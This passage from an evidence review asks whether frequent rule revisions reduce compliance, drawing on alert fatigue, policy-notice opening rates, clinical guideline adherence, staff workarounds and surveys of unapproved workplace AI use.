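But the study was observational, so other explanations are possible. Clinicians who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients, and may reasonably put other problems first. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of conditions, but this may not have been enough. They also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Alert fatigue cannot explain this, and they suspected that an unmeasured difference between patients was responsible.

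Many of the reminders may also have been wrong for the patient. Clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert, and the researchers could not review over a million of them by hand. Cause and effect could also run the other way. A reminder to give a vaccine presumably stops once the clinician gives it, but returns if the clinician ignores it. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even if the reminders had no effect on their attention.

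Ancker and colleagues also tested directly for habituation, which they called desensitisation. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, they should accept a new reminder often at first and then less and less. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, showed this pattern. The researchers thought acceptance probably declined because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

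This is evidence against habituation to individual reminders over a period of months, though six reminders are not many. It does not rule out habituation to the format. Clinicians who had already seen thousands of similar reminders might have paid little attention to a new one from its first day, so their response rate would have had no early peak to decline from. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that the large number of alerts could have hidden an effect. They also cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

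A trial by Baseman and others, which Ancker and colleagues also describe, is closer to policy notices because it involved public health messages sent by e-mail, fax or text. For each additional message per week, the odds that recipients could recall a message's content fell by 41%. People who cannot remember what a notice said are unlikely to act on it, although remembering it does not mean they will comply.

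### How many people open notices of changed terms?

Many people never get a personal notice when terms change. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) found that 73% of website privacy policies in 2021 had a statement about future changes, and 22% of those, or about 16% of all the policies, promised to notify users personally. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examined 14 policy changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, chosen to show different ways of announcing them. The platforms e-mailed ordinary users about four of the changes, and whether they did so was not connected to how much the change affected people.

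When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, companies e-mailed people their updated privacy policies. In one week, the e-mail delivery company SparkPost handled over 100 million messages with "privacy" in the subject line. Recipients opened 11.48% of them, a lower rate than usual. Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune* a higher estimate from the marketing firm PostUp, that 15% to 20% of Americans were opening the e-mails.

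These figures are old and come from an exceptional week. Many of the messages went to marketing lists, whose members may have forgotten the company. MediaPost's *GDPR Day Was May 25* (2018) quotes an executive at SendGrid, another e-mail delivery company, as saying that most companies e-mailed their entire subscriber list. Employees have more reason to open an e-mail from their employer, so these rates probably underestimate how many would open a notice about an AI policy.

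Low opening rates for policy notices are evidence of habituation only if the same people used to open more of them. Many people do not read a policy even the first time they see it. In one experiment described in *Bolder is Better* (2021), only 26% of participants read the privacy policy of a fictitious social network they were joining, and those who did spent an average of 74 seconds on its nearly 8,000 words. The network was new to them, so they could not have been tired of revisions to its policy. To show that revisions reduce reading, a researcher would have to follow the same people through several notices.

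A few court cases involve people who ignored several notices. *You've Got Email* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2026) describes an August 2026 ruling by a US appeals court about a Thermo Fisher Scientific employee. The company had e-mailed him four times about an agreement to settle disputes outside court, and the evidence showed that he never opened the messages. He said he received a lot of work e-mail, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Thermo Fisher may have hit “send”* (2026). An employer can therefore send four notices to a work address without reaching someone, but this case doesn't establish how common that is or whether he would have opened a single notice.

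### New rules in a familiar format

Unlike most of these signals, such as a pop-up that is identical every day, a notice of a changed rule has new content that is usually worth reading. The habituation argument therefore applies to rule revisions only if people overlook new content when the format is familiar.

Two sets of experiments suggest that people often stop noticing repeated alerts. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed the text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to a summary by Vance and colleagues. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the team repeated the experiment with different amounts of prior exposure. More exposure cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third, but it had no such effect when people had to interact with the changed text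 before they could close the box.

The app-store experiment supports the same conclusion over a longer period. Each app had a different list of permissions, so students had something new to check every time. About 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the content often mattered. Adherence still fell steeply when the warning's design stayed the same. But accepting a forbidden app did the students no harm, and people might stay more alert if missing a notice had got them into trouble at work.

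E-mailed notices are also easier to ignore than pop-ups, because people can leave them unopened. New content cannot attract attention if it is visible only after the message is opened. Habituation can spread from one policy notice to the next only if the notices look alike before they are opened and reading earlier ones has seldom made a difference to the reader.

An e-mail from Tile, a company that makes tracking devices, fits this description well. *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Tile told account holders about new terms in October 2023 under the heading "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy". Many companies use almost the same heading. The new terms changed how disputes would go to arbitration, which matters a lot to someone who later wants to sue but not to most people when the e-mail arrives.

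LinkedIn's September 2025 e-mail about sharing data with its parent company, Microsoft, gave users who objected an immediate reason to read it. According to Open Terms Archive, LinkedIn had switched the sharing on by default, so these users had to opt out. They could still have missed the e-mail if they took it for another routine update.

A useful message inside the e-mail does not solve that problem. When Dropbox added an arbitration clause in March 2014, its e-mail described the changes in bullet points, according to the decision in *Sifuentes v. Dropbox, Inc* (2022). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time to Rethink Amending Online Agreements* (2022) reports that the user who sued said he had never opened any of the company's e-mails about its terms. He had an interest in saying so, but the court found that Dropbox could not show he knew of the changes.

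People can also ignore notices without being habituated to them, because they have correctly learned that most are not worth reading. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. Suppose an employer sends twelve notices a year about its AI policy, and two of them change what staff may do. An employee who cannot tell them apart and follows this pattern will open one in six, and will usually miss an important change. If the employer sent only the two important notices, the same employee would have good reason to open both.

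How often the policy changes may therefore matter less than how many changes affect the reader. Going from two notices a year to six adds only four messages to the thousands an office worker receives, which is unlikely to cause much habituation by itself. But if the four extra notices announce corrected typos, staff learn to put off reading e-mails about the AI policy.

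## Do clinicians follow guidelines less when the guidelines change often?

Clinical guidelines recommend how health workers should treat patients and prevent infection. Researchers in this field usually call compliance "adherence". The most direct evidence on frequent changes comes from outbreaks of infectious disease, when hospitals have sometimes issued new instructions every day.

### Infection control during outbreaks

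*Barriers and facilitators to healthcare workers' adherence with infection prevention and control* (Houghton, Meskell and colleagues, 2020) examined why staff did or did not follow guidelines for diseases such as SARS, MERS, influenza and tuberculosis. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research, released the review in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

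The review by Houghton and colleagues is a qualitative evidence synthesis. In this type of review, researchers collect studies that used interviews, focus groups or observation, sort what participants said into themes, and write a finding for each theme. They do not pool numbers, so they cannot estimate how much a barrier lowers adherence. Houghton and colleagues found 36 suitable studies, analysed 20 of them and arrived at 26 findings.

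Six of the 20 studies contributed to the finding that guidelines changed so often that healthcare workers felt overwhelmed and often could not keep up with the latest version. One worker recalled that during the SARS outbreak the information "changed on more than a daily basis", and was sure that even managers were sometimes confused about which directives to follow. Staff who were busy with patients had no time to sit at a computer and read each directive word by word.

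Houghton and colleagues had moderate confidence in this finding. They used GRADE-CERQual, a grading system in which every finding starts at high confidence. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies had weak methods, if the data fit the finding poorly, if there were too few data, or if the studies covered settings too different from the one in question. They had minor concerns about the methods and moderate concerns about the amount of data and the settings. Moderate confidence means that the finding is probably a fair account of what healthcare workers experienced. Nobody in this review measured how much frequent change affects adherence.

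None of the seven tuberculosis studies contributed to the finding. Tuberculosis guidelines presumably change more slowly than those for a new disease, so this is consistent with rapid revision causing the problem. But outbreaks also bring fear, extra work and shortages, any of which could stop staff from keeping up with the guidelines.

How hospitals announced changes may have mattered as much as how many they made. Houghton and colleagues had high confidence that staff found clear communication of new information vital. One participant complained that updates came only by e-mail, although nurses and housekeeping staff do not sit down at a computer before they start work. These staff missed changes because they were sent by e-mail, and would have missed a single change for the same reason.

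Staff also cared about why a rule had changed. A nurse in one study said that "as supplies ran out the 'rules' changed", and that surgical masks and plastic aprons then counted as effective. The nurse worried that the hospital had changed the rule only because of the shortage. Because the revision loosened the rule, the damage was to trust and might show up only when the hospital next asked staff to do something difficult.

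AI usage rules usually change every few months or years, not every few days. The outbreak studies show that rules can change too fast for people to keep up, but employers probably don't revise their AI policies that fast now.

### The 2026 review of COVID-19

Many of the same researchers returned to the subject after the pandemic. Cochrane's *What factors influence whether healthcare workers follow (IPC) guidelines for COVID-19?* (September 2026) draws on much more research.

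| | 2020 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | SARS, MERS, influenza, tuberculosis | COVID-19 |
| Eligible studies | 36 | 170 |
| Studies analysed | 20 | 26 |
| Analysed studies from high-income countries | 12 | 7 |
| Findings | 26 | 27 |
| High, moderate and low confidence | 3, 18 and 5 | 12, 12 and 3 |
| Does the summary list changing guidelines as a barrier? | Yes | No |

According to the 2026 summary, healthcare workers found guidelines easier to follow when managers supported them and communicated clearly. They found it harder when they were busy or short-staffed, or when patients refused to wear masks. They also needed training, space and protective equipment that fitted.

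A summary of 27 findings has to leave some out, so staff may have had trouble with changing guidelines even though the summary doesn't mention them. Still, the omission suggests that the researchers considered other barriers more important. This is a little surprising, because most of the data come from 2020, when advice on COVID-19 was changing quickly.

The choice of studies may explain part of the difference. Most of the studies in the 2026 analysis come from low- and middle-income countries, and staff who lack masks or somewhere to wash their hands may rarely mention new versions of a guideline. But *Infection prevention and control in nursing homes under pandemic-level pressure* reports interviews with 22 nursing-home workers in Sweden, who also talked mainly about the presence of leaders, clear information and resources. The wish for clear information could be partly a response to change,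 since instructions that have stayed the same for years are less likely to confuse people.

### Four steps between a guideline and a patient

In 1996, Pathman proposed that doctors go through four steps before a guideline affects their patients: awareness, agreement, adoption (deciding to use the guideline) and adherence (using it when it applies). Awareness and adherence correspond to knowing a rule and following it, and adoption is close to compliance intention. Agreement is a separate step because a doctor can know what a guideline recommends and think it wrong.

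*Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of 29 recommendations to find the points at which doctors stop short of following a guideline. A Swedish survey, *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden*, reports that overall adherence in that review was only 35%.

A loss of this size can result from smaller losses at each step. If 77% of doctors got through each step, then out of every 100, 77 would be aware of a recommendation, 59 would also agree with it, 46 would adopt it and 35 would adhere to it. This example assumes equal losses, but real losses differ from step to step.

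Suppose a publisher then revises the recommendation, and after some months only 50 of the 100 doctors have heard of the new version. If the later steps work as before, 23 will adhere to it. Adherence would fall by just as much if all 77 heard of the change but only half of them agreed with it. More announcements could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

A study of hospital doctors in Khartoum, *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital*, is unusual in separating the use of a guideline from the use of its current version. Of the doctors, 92% were aware of guidelines on high blood pressure, 71% said they used them, 58% used updated ones, and only 38% adhered to them. About 13 in every 100 doctors therefore seem to have been using an old version. This 13-point drop was smaller than the 21-point drop between knowing about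 the guidelines and using them, and the 20-point drop between using an updated version and adhering to it. If these figures are right, giving every doctor the current version would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between awareness and adherence.

Disagreement with guidelines was a common barrier to following them in the Netherlands. For *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?*, Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues (2009) held six focus groups with 30 general practitioners about 56 recommendations from national guidelines. The doctors disagreed with 68% of the recommendations, often because they thought the advice did not suit particular patients. They did not know the exact content of 46%, and for 27% they lacked motivation or found it hard to give up old routines. These are percentages of recommendations, so they do not measure how many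 doctors held each view.

A revision can affect each of these barriers. It makes existing knowledge out of date and requires doctors to change their routines, but it can also remove a recommendation that they had good reason to reject. The doctors objected to 14% of the recommendations as incomplete or out of date, which is a complaint about too little revision.

### Many guidelines, each changing slowly

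The Dutch College of General Practitioners had more than 80 guidelines at the time and issued eight to ten new or updated ones each year. Even if all of these had been updates, the average guideline would have changed only once every eight to ten years. But a doctor trying to keep up with all of them would have had a new or updated guideline to read every five to seven weeks. Lugtenberg and colleagues suggested that doctors might be facing too many guidelines, which would help explain why they did not know the content better.

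Hospital staff have even more documents to follow. In *Breaking the rules*, Carthey, Walker and colleagues (2011) counted between 192 and 457 policies and guidelines on the internal websites of three London hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. They estimated that about 75 applied to one elderly patient having emergency surgery for a broken hip. A doctor in charge of anaesthetics would have to check the publications of 21 organisations. One trust's medicines policy was 122 pages long, and operating-theatre staff said they could never find the part about controlled drugs.

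Carthey and colleagues argue that the constant flow of guidelines makes staff less likely to comply with the important ones, but they did not measure compliance. Their count of guidelines is good evidence that staff have too many rules to follow, but it doesn't show how often the guidelines change.

Still, people with more documents to follow face more revisions, as in the San José example. If the 75 documents for the hip patient changed as slowly as the Dutch guidelines, between seven and ten of them would change every year. An employer could therefore reduce the number of changes its staff face by merging or deleting policies, even if it revised the remaining ones as often as before.

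Revision can also leave outdated rules in circulation. Carthey and colleagues describe an inquiry into the death of a patient after the cancer drug vincristine was accidentally injected into the spine. The inquiry found that the ward had two versions of its haematology guidelines. Each revision can add another version unless someone removes the old ones.

### How long does a revised guideline take to reach patients?

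New resuscitation guidelines appeared worldwide in December 2005. *Time needed for a regional emergency medical system to implement resuscitation Guidelines* (Berdowski, Schmohl and colleagues, 2009) used recordings from defibrillators, the machines that deliver electric shocks to restart a normal heartbeat, to find out when ambulance crews in one Dutch region began to follow them. The timing of shocks and chest compressions showed which version a crew had used. Like the cracked passwords from North Carolina, the recordings show what people actually did.

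Crews took 17 months from the publication of the 2005 guidelines to reach the point where they used them in over 80% of cases. Of the 1,672 resuscitations between July 2005 and January 2008, 49% followed the 2000 guidelines, 36% the 2005 guidelines, and 7% a mix of both. Some of the 49% took place before the 2005 guidelines came out, so not all of them were failures to comply. In another 2% (31 cases), crews still used the 1992 guidelines, which were already one version out of date when the study began.

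A delay like this does more harm when revisions come more often. The resuscitation guidelines were due for their next revision in 2010, so the 17 months took up a little over a quarter of the five-year cycle. The same delay would take up 71% of a two-year cycle, and with yearly revisions crews would never reach 80% before the next version arrived. Berdowski and colleagues thought better implementation could cut the delay to six months, which would still be half of a one-year cycle.

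This calculation assumes that clinicians take equally long to adopt every revision. They might adopt revisions faster with practice, or more slowly if they expect another version.

Part of the delay comes from having to relearn a practised skill. Bigham, Koprowicz and Kiss, in *Survival unchanged 5 months after implementing the 2005 American Heart Association … guidelines*, found no significant improvement in survival five months after ambulance services implemented the new guidelines. They suggested that crews were slow to acquire the knowledge and skills, and had to "rechoreograph" how they worked together. If so, a team that knows a new guideline well and agrees with it may still carry it out badly at first.

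Organisations can also delay a change before it reaches individual staff. *Implementation of new guidelines in the prehospital services*, a national survey in Norway, reports that ambulance staff could not use a new guideline until their regional health trust had approved it. Disagreement with the content may have slowed approval, and some services were still planning to introduce the guideline when the study ended.

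In England, 48 of 73 hospital trusts named money as a barrier to implementing guidelines, 22 named staffing and five named time, according to *The implementation of cardiac arrest treatment recommendations in English acute NHS trusts*. The researchers suspected that some trusts had not had long enough to act on the recommendations since they came out, although no trust gave this as a reason.

Many AI policy changes require no new equipment or team practice, so employees could in principle comply the next day. The delays in emergency medicine are therefore probably too long to use as an estimate for these changes. But ambulance crews have instructors, and their equipment keeps a record that supervisors can check. Employees who receive a new AI policy by e-mail often have no instructor and no such record, which could make them slower to comply.

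Some people may hardly notice a revision if nobody trains them. *Introduction of the 2005 cardiopulmonary resuscitation guidelines did not increase return of spontaneous circulation* compared records from before and after the change in a doctor-staffed ambulance system. The doctors changed how they used several drugs and gave fewer manual shocks. Bystanders attempted resuscitation in 35% of cases, with no difference between the two periods, and the researchers concluded that the guidelines had apparently not reached the public.

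Other clinicians hear about a change and decide against it. *Changes in cardiac arrest patients' temperature management*, a Chinese survey about the 2015 resuscitation guidelines, reports that 32% of doctors and 39% of nurses said they would not change the temperature to which they cooled patients after cardiac arrest. These figures cover only respondents who already knew about cooling, fewer than one in five of those surveyed. The 2015 revision widened the recommended range but still included the lower temperatures used before, so many of those who would not change may have been complying anyway.

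### Was revision the cause?

Interviews are good at showing how a rule change causes problems for the people expected to follow it. Without them, researchers might not have learned that hospital staff missed updates because they came by e-mail, or that a change made during a shortage made people suspicious. But participants know only what happened to them, so a nurse who felt overwhelmed by changing instructions cannot know how well the ward would have followed stable ones in the same outbreak.

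Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues (2011), in *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, followed up the Dutch focus groups with a questionnaire, which 264 of 703 general practitioners completed. Of these, 35% said they had difficulty changing their routines to follow guidelines. On average, 9% said that not knowing a recommendation was a barrier to following it. If these doctors judged themselves correctly, old habits are a more common problem than not knowing the guidelines.

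Doctors may, however, misjudge what they do not know and overestimate their adherence. On average, 77% of respondents agreed with the statement "I follow this recommendation in practice". Other studies had found that Dutch general practitioners departed from national guidelines in about a third of their prescriptions. The two figures concern different recommendations, so they are only roughly comparable.

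Recommendations with more reported barriers had lower reported adherence, with a correlation of −0.82. As in the security surveys, some respondents may have reported barriers to justify not following a recommendation. The survey had no question about how often each recommendation had changed, so its results cannot link any of the barriers to revision.

Before-and-after studies can show that behaviour changed and when. The Dutch defibrillator recordings are convincing evidence that the 2005 revision changed what crews did, because crews would be unlikely to switch to the new sequence of shocks and compressions by chance. A general decline in compliance is much weaker evidence that revisions had an effect. In *When Risk Persists* (2026), a survey of healthcare workers at two points in the COVID-19 pandemic, the share who always removed and replaced protective equipment according to protocol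 fell from 55% to 20%. Changing rules might have contributed, but so might tiredness or less fear of the virus.

The details of that survey suggest that confusion about the rules was not the main cause. In both rounds, about 93% of workers said they used protective equipment with COVID-19 patients, and over 91% still took the required precautions after contact with bodily fluids. The declines came in routine tasks such as changing equipment and disinfecting personal items. This pattern fits workers who were tired or less afraid and saved effort where the risk seemed low. Workers who had lost track of the rules would probably have made mistakes in dangerous situations too.

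A randomised trial can deal with many of these problems. The review *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis…* describes a trial by Fretheim and others that assigned medical practices either to receive a guideline in the usual way or to get extra help with it, including visits, feedback on performance and computer reminders. The extra help improved the prescribing of thiazides, a type of blood-pressure drug, but made no significant difference to the other outcomes. The trial varied the support that doctors received, not how often their guideline changed. In a similar trial of revision frequency, researchers could send some practices each change as it was made and others the same changes together once a year.

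## What do people do when they cannot keep up with the rules?

People who cannot keep up with the rules usually keep working without catching up first. They find a workaround and reuse it if it works.

People use workarounds to get past an obstacle, such as an approved tool that doesn't work or an official procedure that takes too long. Someone who still follows an old version of the rules because they missed a revision is not using a workaround, because they don't know of any obstacle. Frequent revision can create obstacles, for instance when a new version requires software that staff do not have yet. Rules that never change also create them, and most of the research is about those rules.

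### How a workaround starts and spreads

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain. The employees had volunteered through a company newsletter, and each interview took about 50 minutes. The interviewers asked about their experience with security policies, and many employees admitted to breaking them without being encouraged to do so.

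The researchers use the term "shadow security" for the measures that security-conscious employees devise when they think they cannot comply with the official policy. All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. One had no encrypted memory stick, so they moved files on an unencrypted one and deleted the copy afterwards. They admitted this was not perfect but said it was quicker than following the policy. Deleting a file does not stop an attacker from recovering it, so the files may have been less secure than the employee thought.

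| What employees reported | Number, out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 |
| Complying slowed their work down | 47 |
| They used unofficial methods to get past a block | 43 |
| They found their own solution because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote passwords down | 37 |
| They used a colleague's account | 13 |
| They kept working copies on their own laptops because of connection problems | 12 |

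These are the numbers of people who brought up each problem in conversation, not estimates for the whole company. The true numbers could be higher because people do not mention everything they do.

A workaround such as sharing accounts can start because people want a new colleague to be able to work, even if they don't think sharing is a good idea. One interviewee described a colleague who used other people's logins until he got his own access to the team's systems, about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

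Workarounds spread because people teach them to each other. At one company, a filter blocked files from outside, so staff asked senders to change the file extension to get them through. An employee called this "the first trick that was taught to me". New employees who are taught the trick may learn it before the rule, or never learn the rule.

Managers help make workarounds normal. Sixty-two interviewees said the company did not communicate enough about security, and 57 said they worked out what security messages meant with their manager or colleagues. The three managers in the study had received no security training, yet one had taken on the job of keeping the team up to date with new requirements. A team like that learns a revised rule as its manager understands it, and another team may learn a different version. Managers also care about productivity, so they have a reason to tolerate shortcuts.

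The people who write the rules may not hear about these workarounds. Eight employees felt that the company had ignored the security problems they reported, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve matters. The security department cannot tell an employee who has given up complaining and found a private workaround from one who is content with the policy. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that companies may take a lack of complaints as proof that everything is well.

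When staff ignore rules without saying so, the people who revise the rules have a mistaken view of what staff do. They might tighten a rule that half the staff already ignore, and hear no more complaints than before. A team with its own way of working also has little reason to read the new version, so revisions may stop affecting its behaviour.

Kirlappos and colleagues did not examine how often the policies changed, so their study cannot show whether revisions lead to more workarounds. They traced workarounds mostly to slow procedures, inflexible systems and too many passwords. One employee carried two laptops because neither allowed all the necessary tasks, the kind of extra effort that uses up a compliance budget. *Comply or die is dead*, from the same research, confirmed its interview results with a survey of 1,256 employees.

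### Workarounds that look like compliance

Some workarounds leave records that show full compliance. Many hospitals use a barcode system when giving medicines. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and a computer raises an alert if the two do not match the doctor's order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines how staff used these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006.

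The researchers combined five methods, because each would have found only some of the workarounds. They watched nurses giving medicines, interviewed staff and hospital leaders, and sat in on meetings about the system. They also took part in one hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong, and reviewed a month of computer records covering more than 300,000 doses at four of the hospitals.

The study found 15 kinds of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the patient's barcode. In another, the nurse records a dose as given before the patient has swallowed it. The remaining seven change a step or add an unauthorised one. For example, nurses muted alarms or scanned one packet twice instead of scanning two. Some staff made extra copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs and carts, or wore them on their belts and sleeves.

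A nurse who scans a copy of a patient's barcode on the doorjamb can be standing next to the wrong patient, but the computer still records a successful scan of the right one. Anyone checking the records for compliance would find no problem, even though the nurse skipped the check that the rule was meant to ensure.

The records did include overrides, in which a nurse documented a medicine without a confirming scan. Nurses overrode the scan for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identifications. These figures do not measure how often nurses used workarounds, because a nurse may have to override the system when a wristband is missing, and the doorjamb trick needs no override. For about three-quarters of the medicine overrides, nurses gave no reason more specific than that the barcode would not scan.

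Koppel and colleagues identified 31 causes of workarounds to barcode scanning, including flat batteries, carts too big for the patient's room, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by a label with a reminder to scan them. Most workarounds had several causes. Nineteen of the 31 causes could lead a nurse to give a medicine without scanning it, so a hospital could not expect to end the practice by fixing the batteries alone.

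Two of the problems resemble those people face when rules keep changing. Some staff did not know the hospital's policies, especially where turnover was high or nurses came from agencies. The system's icon for extra information about a medicine also looked the same whether or not the information had been updated, so nurses missed updates. People overlook e-mails about new terms of service for much the same reason.

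But the study also reports that the hospitals reduced several of the workarounds by continuing to modify the barcode systems and their own policies. Koppel and colleagues do not give before-and-after figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, it is a reason to doubt that revision in general drives people to workarounds, since a revision that removes an obstacle should make them less common.

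The most established workarounds are probably the hardest to find. Koppel and colleagues checked what they saw against hospital policy, but they suspected that they had missed some former workarounds that had become accepted as "best practices". Staff can also hide mistakes without meaning to deceive anyone. The research review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study of nurses who avoided making required error reports by redefining what an error was.

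### When the workaround is better than the rule

Breaking a rule is sometimes the right decision. A nurse may give an urgent medicine without scanning it, or skip scanning a wristband to avoid waking a patient. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds and thought some could benefit patients. Catchpole, in *Toward the modelling of safety violations in healthcare systems*, argues that violations usually come from well-intentioned professionals coping with badly designed systems. This is an opinion article, but the long list of causes in Koppel's barcode study supports the argument.

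Bans on AI can also burden some employees much more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that did not allow generative AI. Some used it secretly, and three used it only on their personal laptops. One participant said they had no choice but to use it in meetings, because finding a message in the chat took a series of key presses while everyone waited. A more senior participant had ignored such use several times and expected to keep doing so as long as colleagues used AI responsibly. The companies may not have considered blind employees at all when they wrote the bans, and employees who hide their use cannot easily point this out.

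People who use a workaround see its benefits every day but rarely see its dangers. In one year, at four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, 23,828 barcode alerts apparently led staff to change the medicine or the patient. That is many possible errors, but fewer than four per thousand scans. A nurse who muted the alarm would have a quieter shift every day and might go a long time before missing a warning that mattered.

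A common workaround is good evidence that a rule gets in the way of work, but much weaker evidence that the rule is unnecessary. Employers can use workarounds as feedback when they revise a rule, as long as they know what it was meant to prevent.

### Unapproved and hidden use of AI

The broadest evidence on AI at work comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey led by University of Melbourne researchers in collaboration with KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

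Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. For example, 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. About 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 57% had hidden their use by not mentioning it or presenting AI-generated content as their own. These figures are almost two years old, and the tools and policies have changed since.

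Even anonymous surveys probably undercount misuse. In the same survey, 47% said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, but 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because many colleagues can know about one person's misuse. Embarrassment may explain some of the rest. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people reported up to 40% less use for themselves than for others. It also warns of "organisational silences", in which nobody talks about using AI and the people who make policy cannot find out how it is being used. This is the same problem as the missing complaints in the shadow security study.

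More recent surveys are narrower. *AI use and employee experience* (Runyon, 2026) covers more than 1,500 legal, tax, accounting and compliance professionals in 26 countries. About 40% had received contradictory guidance from clients and their own leadership, some encouraging AI and some discouraging it. The Thomson Reuters Institute published the research, and its parent company sells AI tools to these professions. Contradictory guidance is also different from changing guidance, since a lawyer whose firm wants more AI and whose client wants none faces conflicting instructions even if neither position ever changes.

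Many people do not know whether a policy exists. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, only about two in five employees reported a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know whether there was one. In the second quarter of 2026, one in five American employees were also unsure whether their organisation had adopted AI tools, according to the polling company Gallup (Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

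People who use AI often do not necessarily know the rules. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, 31 of the 36 most frequent users were unaware of any policy or unclear about its details, compared with 28 of the other 29 respondents. The study did not establish whether a policy existed, so some who knew of none may have been right. In IT Brew's *More than one-third of IT pros aren't confident employees know AI policies*, a 2026 trade survey of 241 people, only 12% were very confident that colleagues using AI knew the relevant policies.

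Polls by companies with something to sell produce more dramatic figures but are less reliable. In January 2025, 98% of 1,023 American workers said their employer provided AI guidelines, according to Resume Now's *AI Compliance Report*. In May 2026, 41% of 1,020 workers polled by the same company said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Employers can hardly have withdrawn their guidelines on that scale, so the samples or the questions must have differed.

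One vendor's poll is at least consistent with the shadow security interviews. MarketingProfs reports that in an August 2025 Cybernews poll of 1,003 employed Americans, 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved. Most of them said their direct manager knew and supported it. If that is roughly right, direct managers know about much of the unapproved use that is hidden from the people who wrote the policy.

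### No policy, an unclear one, a ban or a change

Rule revision is only one of several possible explanations for a high rate of unapproved AI use. Another is that there is no policy, so people have to guess. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelance workers for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* and found that they often inferred permission from the job itself. If a client wanted 500 spreadsheet tasks done within days, one freelancer took that as "a clear green light for AI". Another said, "I would certainly follow the rules if there were any."

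Written rules did not solve the problem, because people misread them. The researchers collected AI policies from clients and showed them to 100 other freelancers. The freelancers' planned use of AI did not differ significantly from what they thought each policy allowed, but they often misjudged what it allowed. They tended to think that a policy allowed more than the client intended when it prohibited AI or limited it to minor tasks, and less when it encouraged AI.

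The wording of the rules was partly to blame. Freelancers considered drafting an e-mail a minor task, but clients considered it a major one if the e-mail was going to a customer. Some policies that clients classed as "no AI" still allowed it for administrative work. These freelancers could have broken the rules while intending to follow them, so a survey that measured only compliance intention would have missed the problem.

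Freelancers who had worked under explicit AI policies before were better at interpreting new ones, so practice may help with revised policies too. But some freelancers followed a previous employer's rules, which often did not match what the new client wanted. An employee could keep following an old version of a policy in the same way.

Bans raise a different problem by discouraging people from admitting violations. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers to tell them about any use of it, but freelancers often took the ban as a reason to keep quiet, since telling the client would confirm that they had broken the rules.

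The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey appears to show that bans backfire. Among employees who used AI, 67% of those whose employer had banned generative AI reported misuse such as uploading company information, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% where the employee was unsure whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

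The comparison is weaker evidence against bans than it seems, because it leaves out everyone who obeyed the ban and stopped using AI. Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. At the company without a ban, 70 people use AI and 23 of them (33%) upload company data. At the other, a ban has persuaded most people to stop, so only 30 use AI and 20 of them (67%) upload company data. The ban has doubled the percentage of AI users who upload data, but slightly reduced their number. These figures are made up, but they are consistent with the survey results. Some employers may also have introduced a ban because their staff were already careless with data.

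A changed policy would be hard to spot in any of these results. Suppose an employer allows a chatbot in January and bans it in June, and an employee who missed the announcement is still using it in July. That employee might report in a survey having used AI without knowing whether it was allowed. Someone whose employer never had a policy might give the same answer, as might someone who read the current policy but could not understand it.

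None of these studies examines whether compliance varies with how often an AI policy is revised. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* does not report whether the organisation's policy changed during the three months of interviews. The surveys are good evidence that many people do not know or follow the rules on AI, but they give no basis for attributing any of this to revision.

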